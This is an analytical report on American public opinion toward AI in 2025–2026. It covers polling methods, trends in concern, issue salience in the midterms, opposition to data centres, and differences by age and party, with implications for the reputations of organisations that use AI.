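# Public opinion toward AI and its effect on the reputation of organisations that use or promote it

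## How attitudes to AI and trust in organisations are measured

Public opinion toward artificial intelligence (AI) is what ordinary people think and feel about computer systems that write text, make images and take decisions that people used to take. Researchers have polled the public about AI for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. In the United States in 2026, more people view AI negatively than positively, although most have used it.

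A company, newspaper, charity or political campaign that uses AI may take on some of people's dislike of the technology. Its reputation, meaning the shared view of it that the public or its customers form over time, could suffer even where the AI performs well. Campaigners for AI safety, who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, run the same risk when they use AI, and must also decide whether to draw on public hostility to it. The evidence on these questions needs care because polls about AI, polls about businesses and sales records measure different things.

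### Direction, intensity and salience

The direction of an opinion is whether it is favourable or unfavourable. Anti-AI sentiment is a negative overall view of AI, which people may report in a survey or show in their conduct. People can hold this view even if they use a chatbot every day. In October 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

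Intensity is how strongly people hold a view. In the same poll, 57% gave a negative answer and 42% a positive one, including 17% who called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% who called it "extremely good". Without those two groups, the sides are level at about 40% each, so the negative lead comes entirely from the extreme answers.

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting, and how much it affects their votes. People can dislike something strongly and still give it little thought. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the issues that matter most to them. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), written for the polling group Navigator Research, reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in answer to such a question, far fewer than named the cost of living.

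How little people think about AI also affects the quality of their answers. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, even though 95% have heard at least a little about it. Pew therefore keeps its wording plain and often offers "not sure" as an answer. When Pew asked members of the public whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, 43% said harm, 24% said benefit and a third were not sure. Yam compared that third to undecided voters, whose answer might change with the news. Without the "not sure" option, many of them would have given an opinion they had only just formed.

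### Opinion of AI, trust in an organisation, and conduct

Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. The great majority of the questions in their database concern what people think, so there is far less evidence about how they feel or act.

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from rating scales that ask whether an organisation is competent or honest, or from conduct such as subscribing and buying. It matters a good deal what the question asks people to trust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21% of Americans thought they could rely on information produced by AI most or almost all of the time. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's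 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives a third wording: "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% answered "a lot" or "some".

The three percentages concern a product, a small group of executives and the whole of American business, so they are not a single finding about "trust in AI". None of them measures opinion of a particular bank or newspaper that people already know. A question about one specific practice comes closer to doing so. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 49% viewed the use of AI to create advertisements negatively, 19% positively and 32% neutrally. But a person who dislikes the practice may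 still buy from a company that follows it.

Conduct is what people do, such as buying, subscribing, donating or cancelling. It can contradict their stated attitudes. In March 2026, only about a fifth of Americans mostly trusted the information AI gave them, yet 51% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had used it to research topics they were curious about. Someone who tells a pollster that they would stop buying from a company that uses AI is predicting their own behaviour, which is still a stated attitude. Sales figures and subscription records are better evidence of what customers do, though they seldom show why.

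### Probability samples and opt-in panels

A poll of a few thousand people can describe a whole country only if the pollster chose them well. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, for example by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. Anyone may join an opt-in panel, often for a small reward. Opt-in polls are cheap and common, but they can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an example he calls appalling. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its probability panel, 3% agreed.

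Pollsters of both kinds weight their results, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting corrects only for the traits used, so it cannot correct for whatever makes a person sign up for online polls. This could be a particular weakness in polls about AI, since people who volunteer for online polls may be more comfortable with technology than those who do not.

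Random selection also lets a pollster calculate the likely error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a figure near one half is about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a sample of 1,320 adults, which gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points. Weighting makes the estimates less precise. Annenberg put its design effect, the factor by which the variance of the estimates grows, at 1.67, so the margin is 2.7 times the square root of 1.67, or about 3.5 points. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in Annenberg's spring survey and 39% in the summer, and a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has a sample of 3,488 adults and a margin of 1.8 points.

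These margins cover only sampling error. Ipsos (2026), which ran the October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, cautions that polls also differ for other reasons. Question wording is one of them, and in polls about AI it makes a larger difference than sampling does.

### Five surveys with five questions

In November 2026, Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five recent American surveys. All five used probability samples. Quinnipiac's interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers, while the other four pollsters surveyed online panels they had recruited at random, mostly by post.

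| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Answers on offer | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | More excited than concerned; more concerned than excited; equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup with Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | More harm; equal amounts; more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
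| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | Five steps from very positive to very negative, with "equal" in the middle; not sure | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in day-to-day life | More good; more harm | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Degrees of good and bad, up to "extremely" | 57% | not offered | 42% |

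Every row has more negative answers than positive ones, which is Roser's main finding. The ratio is almost six to one in Pew's survey but only about four to three in Ipsos's.

Much of the variation between surveys is associated with whether they offer a middle answer. Many people choose a middle answer when there is one, and the positive share is 9% in the Pew and Gallup surveys, compared with 42% in the Ipsos survey, which offers none. The middle answer also draws disproportionately from people who would otherwise answer positively. Among people who took a side, the positive share was about 15% for Pew, 19% for Gallup, 32% for Annenberg, 38% for Quinnipiac and 42% for Ipsos. Many people who call AI "good" when they have to choose seem to hold that view mildly, and choose the middle answer when they can.

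Some people who choose the middle answer probably have mixed feelings rather than no strong feelings. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about excitement and concern separately, and found that 35% of Americans were at least somewhat excited and 80% were at least somewhat concerned. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both. Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, so someone who is excited about AI but a little more worried counts as "more concerned than excited". Pew's 9% therefore understates the share of Americans who see anything exciting in AI.

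The middle option cannot explain all the differences in the results, because the five questions also differ in other ways. Pew asks about feelings, Annenberg about the next ten years, Quinnipiac about a person's own daily life and Ipsos about society. Asking about the person rather than society changes the answers. When Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad "for them personally", 50% said good and 49% said bad, ABC News reported. The survey dates seem to matter less. When Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, nearly the same as in March.

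Changing the wording of a poll question can create a false trend. In 2021 Pew Research Center gave a short definition before its question and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs"; since 2022 it has asked simply about AI. The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited was 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new, so the change probably did little to distort the series. Comparing Pew's figure for one year with Quinnipiac's for the next would be much less reliable.

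### Why cause and effect need an experiment

Suppose a poll found that readers who know their newspaper uses AI trust it less than other readers do. Any of three explanations would fit this result. Learning about the AI might have lowered their trust. They might have already distrusted the paper, gone looking for faults, and noticed the AI that way. Or another trait, such as a general suspicion of big companies, might have led them both to find out about the AI and to distrust the paper.

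It is hard to tell from survey data whether using AI improves people's opinion of it. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in the summer of 2026, 54% of Americans who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. People may come to like AI as they use it, or those who dislike it may avoid it. Income may also explain part of the difference. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 62% of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in households earning under $50,000, and the richer group was also twice as likely to expect more good than harm from AI. Interviewing the same people twice, as Annenberg did with most of its panel, helps somewhat, but something else in their lives may have changed between the interviews.

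Gallup's 27% is the share of people who trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but there is no figure for how much the same people would trust businesses that used no AI. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the distrust is due to AI and how much is due to business.

A randomised experiment can measure how believing that AI was used affects trust. Researchers might show one news article to 1,000 people, telling a randomly chosen half that AI wrote it and the other half that a journalist did. Everyone then rates how much they trust the newspaper. Because the labels are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, income and prior opinion of the press, as well as in traits that nobody thought to measure. Any gap between their average ratings must therefore come from the label or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a gap chance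 is likely to produce. If the AI group's average is lower, the gap is a trust penalty, which is the fall in trust when people learn or believe that AI was used, compared with the same work thought to be human.

The design shows cause and effect only in the situation the researchers set up. A label that fills the top of a screen in a study draws more attention than a line of small print, and giving a rating a minute after reading is different from cancelling a subscription. A newspaper could get closer to real behaviour by showing an AI disclosure, a statement that it used AI, to a random half of its website's visitors and counting how many in each half subscribe. The comparison group also affects the result. Some researchers compare an AI label with no label, but people who see no label may suspect AI anyway. In a Gallup survey, 79% of Americans said they had seen advertisements in the past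 30 days that looked AI-made. Such suspicion would make the measured penalty smaller than it would be in a comparison with work that people firmly believed to be human.

Researchers use rating scales of different lengths, so they often convert the difference between two groups' average ratings into Cohen's d. They do this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. If trust averages 4.6 out of 7 with the human label and 4.3 with the AI label, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

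## How negative American opinion is, and how much people care

Five polls from a single year can show that American opinion of AI is negative, but finding out whether it is getting worse requires asking the same question over time. Pew Research Center has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021. The results below come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

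| Year | More excited | More concerned | Concerned minus excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 19 points | 45% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 23 points | 46% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42 points | 36% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 40 points | 38% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 38% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 43 points | 37% |

Concern rose by 15 points in five years, and 14 of those points came between 2022 and 2023. Over that year, the group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the mostly excited group by 5, so on balance the newly worried seem to have come mainly from the mixed group. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in 2022, and it was probably the first AI system many Americans could hold a conversation with. The timing suggests that chatbots caused the rise, but yearly figures cannot separate the effect of the product from that of the news coverage around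 it.

Since 2023 the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. The rise from 50% to 52% in the latest year could be due to chance. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the difference between two surveys of that precision has a margin of about 2.5 points.

### Whether opinion turned in 2026

News coverage in 2026 was more dramatic. In August, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described "snowballing opposition" to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Three weeks later, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) said that fears about AI had "burst into the open in recent days" after warnings that the technology could be disastrous.

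Pew's latest survey dates from June, so it can't be used to test either description. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good is more useful here because the pollster asked it in both March and September. The second round of interviews took place after Rothschild's article, on 24–27 September according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The answers barely differed from those in March. If the summer's protests and the September warnings changed the public's overall verdict on AI, the change was too small for this poll to detect.

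Answers to narrower questions have moved much more. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Pew found that the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Support for data centres "plummeted" in a poll by Politico and the research firm Public First, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

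One of two ways to reconcile these results with Pew's flat line is that age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A reporter writing about young people in 2026 could therefore describe a real change, even though the national total hardly moved.

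The other lies in Pew's question, which records when people change sides but not when their feelings deepen. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 gives the same answer in 2026, however much more worried they have become. The series could therefore miss growing alarm about jobs and the environment among the half of the country that was already on the negative side. The headlines were wrong if they meant that Americans suddenly turned against AI in 2026, since most of that shift had happened by 2023. They may have been right that people who already disliked AI found more to object to.

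### How strongly people feel

In the October Ipsos poll, 17% of people called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". When Ipsos asked people about their own lives, 15% said AI was extremely bad for them and 3% said it was extremely good, according to ABC News.

The two sides differ in intensity as well as in size. About three in ten of the people who called AI bad for society chose the extreme answer, compared with about one in twenty of those who called it good. AI therefore has many mild supporters but very few enthusiasts. A business that advertises its use of AI to the general public has roughly eight strong critics in its audience for every strong admirer. Because of rounding alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about seven to twelve, and a particular company's customers may not resemble the public. About four in five Americans chose neither extreme.

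Data centres seem to arouse stronger feelings. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) surveyed 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October. Building new data centres was "very bad" for the country according to 32% and "somewhat bad" according to 20%, while 9% said "very good" and 17% "somewhat good". About six in ten critics chose the stronger answer, so opposition is firm, but it is much less intense than disapproval of Donald Trump. In the same survey, 85% of those who disapproved of him as president did so strongly.

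These figures do not directly measure opinions of AI. The question described data centres as buildings that house servers "for storing and transmitting data" and did not mention AI. "Very bad" is also milder than "extremely bad", so more people will choose it whatever the subject.

### Society and the self

Americans are less negative about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. The two negative answers in the Ipsos poll differ by eight points, so at least 8% of Americans think AI is bad for society without thinking it is bad for them.

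Pew found the same gap with a different question. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), it asked 5,119 adults in February what impact they expected AI to have over the next 20 years. Their answers appear below beside those from Ipsos. The net score is the positive share minus the negative share.

| Poll | Subject | Negative | Positive | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
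| Ipsos | Society | 57% | 42% | −15 |
| Ipsos | Themselves | 49% | 50% | +1 |
| Pew | Society | 40% | 16% | −24 |
| Pew | Themselves | 31% | 23% | −8 |

In both polls, the net score is 16 points better for respondents themselves than for society. Pew offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" as answers, while Ipsos offered neither. Pew also asked about the next two decades, while Ipsos asked about AI as it is now. The gap appears despite these differences, which suggests that it reflects what people think and not the wording of one questionnaire.

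Part of the explanation may be that people know their own lives at first hand but learn about society mostly from the news. Workers in secure jobs can also consistently believe that AI will destroy many jobs but not their own; 65% told Ipsos there was a high risk of such job losses. Or people may assume that harm will fall on others, in which case their answers about their own lives are too hopeful. Neither poll can distinguish between these possibilities.

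Experience with chatbots probably contributes too. Gottfried and colleagues asked people whether using chatbots helped or hurt them in several respects. Thirty per cent of all adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that they hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users reported a gain and one in ten a loss. The balance was almost as good for how well informed users felt, narrower for creativity (21% of all adults said helped, 11% hurt), and slightly negative for relationships. The clearest benefits are personal, and they would do little to improve anyone's view of AI's effect on the country.

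### Why use has grown alongside dislike

The share of American adults who reported using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Pew changed its wording between the two surveys. In 2024, it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and it asked whether they had "ever used" one. That wording counted people who had tried a chatbot only once, so the change is unlikely to account for the rise. In 2026, 24% of adults used chatbots daily, including 4% who did so "almost constantly".

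Americans' use of AI and their dislike of it are both much higher than in 2021, but they rose at different times. Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. By 2026 that share had reached 44%, while concern stayed at the same level. Most Americans who became worried about AI must therefore have done so before they had used ChatGPT.

This is a little surprising, because people who use AI tend to think better of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country. If everyone who took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026 had adopted the opinions of a typical heavy user, the 16-point rise in use would have cut the national share of negative answers by about four points (16% of 25). Pew's measure of concern instead rose from 51% to 52%. The calculation is rough because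 it mixes two survey questions, and the expected fall may be only a point or two because most new users are not heavy users. Still, it doesn't support the hope that Americans will warm to AI as they get used to it. Either new users keep their doubts, or using AI does improve people's opinion of it and bad news about AI cancels the gain.

The simplest explanation for why people keep using AI they think is bad is that they judge its usefulness and its social harm separately, as they do with cars or social media. The figures on productivity support this explanation. People also use chatbots for things that matter to them. Searching for information is the most common purpose (42% of adults), but 20% have sought medical advice from a chatbot and 10% have sought emotional support.

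Some AI use is also not entirely voluntary. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, where they may do so because of an employer or a deadline. Search engines place AI summaries above their results, so people can read them without choosing to use AI. Sixty percent of adults say they read these summaries, and another 10% are not sure whether they do.

Competition could have a similar effect. A student may believe that everyone would learn more without chatbots, but use one anyway because the rest of the class does. That would explain both the high use and the gap between how people view AI's effect on society and its effect on themselves, but Pew's questions do not test it. The difference between private usefulness and public harm is the best supported of these explanations, and pressure at work and default settings probably also contribute.

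Customers who use chatbots themselves will not necessarily welcome an organisation's use of AI. People who use a chatbot choose the task and keep the time they save, whereas a newspaper or bank that uses one makes that choice and keeps that time itself.

### How often AI comes to mind

Very few Americans name AI when Gallup asks them, in an open question, what they think is the most important problem facing the United States. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table includes answers about AI under "advancement of computers/technology". That category drew less than 0.5% in 2025 and again from May to July 2026, then 1% in August, September and October. By comparison, 26% named the government and 17% inflation. In a sample of 1,000, 1% is ten people, so the increase may amount to a handful of respondents.

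Other questions that allow only one answer give similar results. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about. The economy came first with 29%, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts, 1% chose AI from a list of issues as the most important for Congress. Similarly, 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in April for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

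The numbers are much larger when pollsters name AI and let people either give several answers or rate each issue separately. The table lists the questions from most to least restrictive. The last row is from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports exit polls of people who voted in the November midterm elections.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Question | AI or data centres | For comparison |
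|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | October | Most important problem, in people's own words | 1% (all technology) | Government 26% |
| Pew Research Center | July | One issue candidates should discuss, in people's own words | Under 4% | Economy 29% |
| Navigator Research | May | Most important issue for Congress, from a list | 1% | Government corruption 15% |
| AP-NORC poll, in EconoTimes | October | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | Economy 85% |
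| Gallup poll, in EconoTimes | October | Data-centre construction "extremely important" to their vote | 30% | Iran 47% |
| CBS News | November | Data centres a major factor in their vote | Over half | Not the most crucial issue |

In the same month, 1% and 35% were both accurate measures of how much Americans cared about AI. The 1% is the share who put technology above everything else in an open question, so it leaves out voters who care about AI but care more about another issue. The 35% is the share who count AI among several things that matter. Polling on the war with Iran shows how much the format can affect the result. Navigator Research found in May that 2% of likely voters put the war first, and AP-NORC found in October that 64% of adults considered it among the most important issues for their vote. Events in the war may explain some of that difference, but the format must account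 for much of it.

Open questions may also miss some concern about AI because people name a related issue instead. Someone who fears that a chatbot will take their job may answer "unemployment", and someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill may answer "the cost of living".

The growth in AI's salience since 2025 is harder to measure. Only Gallup's open question allows a direct comparison, and the share naming AI there rose from less than 0.5% to 1%. Navigator Research has no earlier figure for comparison because it did not offer AI as an option in any of its four previous surveys, which ran from February 2025 to February 2026. It added AI to the list in May, which is a small sign that pollsters had begun to take the issue seriously.

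Americans have heard a lot about AI, but it matters less to their votes than health care does. When the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026) polled 1,033 registered voters in June, 48% had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. Yet in October, 69% told AP-NORC that health care was among the most important issues for their vote, about twice the share who said the same of AI.

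### What the midterms add

The economy was the top issue in the November 2026 elections. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported in October that 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote. Voters' leading priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), and economic concerns also came first in NBC's exit polls (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

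Over half of voters told CBS News that data centres were a major factor in their vote. Large majorities, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race, opposed having one in their community. But a major factor doesn't necessarily change a vote. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but most people who called themselves Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

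The most suggestive case is Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race. CBS News (2026) reported on election night that voters who opposed building them nearby supported the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won. Brown also had large leads among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was in bad shape. Many voters must belong to several of these groups, so the exit poll cannot show whether data centres won Brown any votes that he would not have won on the economy.

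Voters also had little reason to choose a party because of AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll in September, 42% trusted Republicans more to handle it and 40% trusted Democrats more, a gap that Rothschild notes is within the margin of error. Rothschild adds that Democrats lacked a unified position and that Republicans other than Trump had more nuanced positions than his. Someone who dislikes AI but sees no clear difference between the parties on it will vote on something else. A small effect on votes in 2026 could therefore reflect the lack of a clear choice between the parties as much as how strongly people feel about AI.

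Data centres may have mattered more than AI itself because they gave people something nearby to oppose and because they stood for other grievances. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future", including debates about inequality and the political influence of technology billionaires. If so, people who vote against a data centre are partly voting against those building it. This would help explain why more than half of voters called data centres a major factor when hardly anyone named AI as the country's biggest problem.

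## Which groups are most hostile

### Age

Older Americans used to worry about AI more than younger ones did. The table gives the share in each age group who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
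| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. It changed by three points or less in the other two age groups. Adults under 30 were the least worried group in 2023. By 2026 only people aged 65 and over had a higher figure, and the four-point difference could be due to chance.

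Estimates for a single age group are less precise than national ones. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports a margin of error of 4.3 points for the 723 respondents under 30 in the February survey, and the June survey was smaller. The eight-point rise among under-30s in the latest year is therefore only slightly more than chance could produce, but the 13-point rise since 2023 is far more than that.

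On other questions, young adults are the most negative group. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over, ABC News reported. In Pew's February survey, 48% of under-30s expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. That gap is partly due to uncertainty, as 21% of the oldest group were not sure, compared with 8% of the youngest. Among people who expected a mainly good or mainly bad effect, 77% of the youngest and 70% of the oldest expected a bad one.

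This pattern is recent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and found close to the opposite. People aged 65 and over agreed most with statements about AI's dangers, while those aged 18 to 24 were one of the few groups slightly in favour of speeding up its development. Gallup (2026) found that opinion worsened between 2025 and 2026, particularly among young adults. Age data from early 2025 is therefore outdated for planning a campaign or product launch.

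### Why young people have soured on AI

Young adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots. In February, 66% of under-30s used them, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) studies this generation, often called Gen Z. According to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March, and asked whether AI made them feel each of five emotions.

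| AI makes me feel | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | People who never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | not asked | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | about the same as 2026 | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Gen Z's excitement about AI fell by 14 points in a year, although about half of them used it at least weekly in both years. Among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points and hope by 11, while anger and anxiety stayed about the same. Anger rose by nine points in Gen Z as a whole, so most of the increase must have come from people who use AI less often.

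The generation that uses AI most is very negative about it, even though users in that generation are far more positive than non-users. Both can be true because a 24-year-old differs from a 70-year-old in much more than chatbot use, most obviously in having a whole career ahead.

Work is the reason researchers mention most. Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, suggests in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that the anger may come from AI worsening the prospects of entry-level workers. Young people's pessimism about AI and work grew at around the same time. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, a bigger rise than in any other age group. Gallup found that the share of employed Gen Z members who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37% to 48% in one year.

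Polls disagree on whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation. In May, CBS News found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and Pew's June figures showed under-30s as likely to expect them as people aged 30 to 64. Young adults seem to have become as pessimistic as the middle-aged, but not more so. They may still be angrier about the prospect, because they are the ones looking for a first job.

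Learning is the other main worry. Eight in ten members of Gen Z think AI tools will probably make it harder for them to learn in future, with 83% of the adults and 74% of those still at school holding this view, Route Fifty reports. The share who agree that AI helps them finish work faster also fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who say it helps them learn faster from 53% to 46%. In Pew's February survey, 25% of under-30s said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said they hurt it, a much narrower margin than among older adults. These answers come from people who know the product well, so unfamiliarity can't explain them.

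Some young people may also use AI because they feel they have to. In a Gallup survey, 52% of school pupils said they would need to know how to use it in further education, and 48% said the same of their future jobs. This pressure could keep use steady even as their opinion of AI worsens. It would also fit a result in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, where the share of under-30s who used AI almost every day fell from 25% in February and March to 14% in June and July, when many schools and colleges were on holiday. But each wave included little more than 200 young adults, so the fall is only just larger than chance would explain.

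Fear for jobs is the best supported of these explanations, because it grew fastest in the age group whose overall opinion worsened most. But it is probably not the only cause. Young adults have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*), and medicine has little to do with their own careers. A more general loss of faith in AI, or in the companies behind it, would explain that result better.

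### Party

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by about 15 points in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that the gap had closed by June 2025. In 2026 Democrats were more negative than Republicans in surveys by Pew, Ipsos and the polling company YouGov, which published its result in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

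| Date | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 31% | about 46% |
| 2023 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Negative impact on society | 43% | 37% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% |
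| October 2026 | Ipsos | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |

Only the first three rows use the same question, so the table cannot show how fast the gap has grown since 2025. YouGov's gap may be the widest partly because its figures count only the strongest answer. Between 2023 and 2025, the Republican figure fell by nine points and the Democratic one rose by five, so the gap closed mostly because Republicans became less worried.

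The change of president in January 2025 probably explains much of this. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his administration has favoured rapid development. Voters often take their views from their party's leaders, and their answers about regulation seem to depend more on who is in power than on AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to Gottfried and colleagues. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%. In Pew's spring 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted their own country. Republicans gave almost the reverse answer.

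In 2024, about 60% of both Democrats and Republicans distrusted American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split in a poll on corporate reputations, where the two parties' views of AI companies were much the same in 2024 but very different in 2026.

Party leaders cannot fully explain Democratic concern about AI, which rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. The gap between the parties does not come from different experience of the technology either. Half of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots, and in Annenberg's summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used AI during the period it asked about.

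Whether AI is now a partisan issue depends on what pollsters ask about. In the October Ipsos poll, the party gap was widest on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans considered a high risk of AI. The figures were 40% and 24% for human extinction, and 68% and 55% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses. The parties argued about inequality long before chatbots, so the gap on that question may have little to do with AI.

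The Washington Examiner reports that 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters, and that opposition was growing faster among Democrats. But Republicans are still more likely to oppose building data centres than to support it, according to Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers*.

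Democrats and Republicans disagree even less about regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation, and most people either trusted neither party on AI or did not know which to trust.

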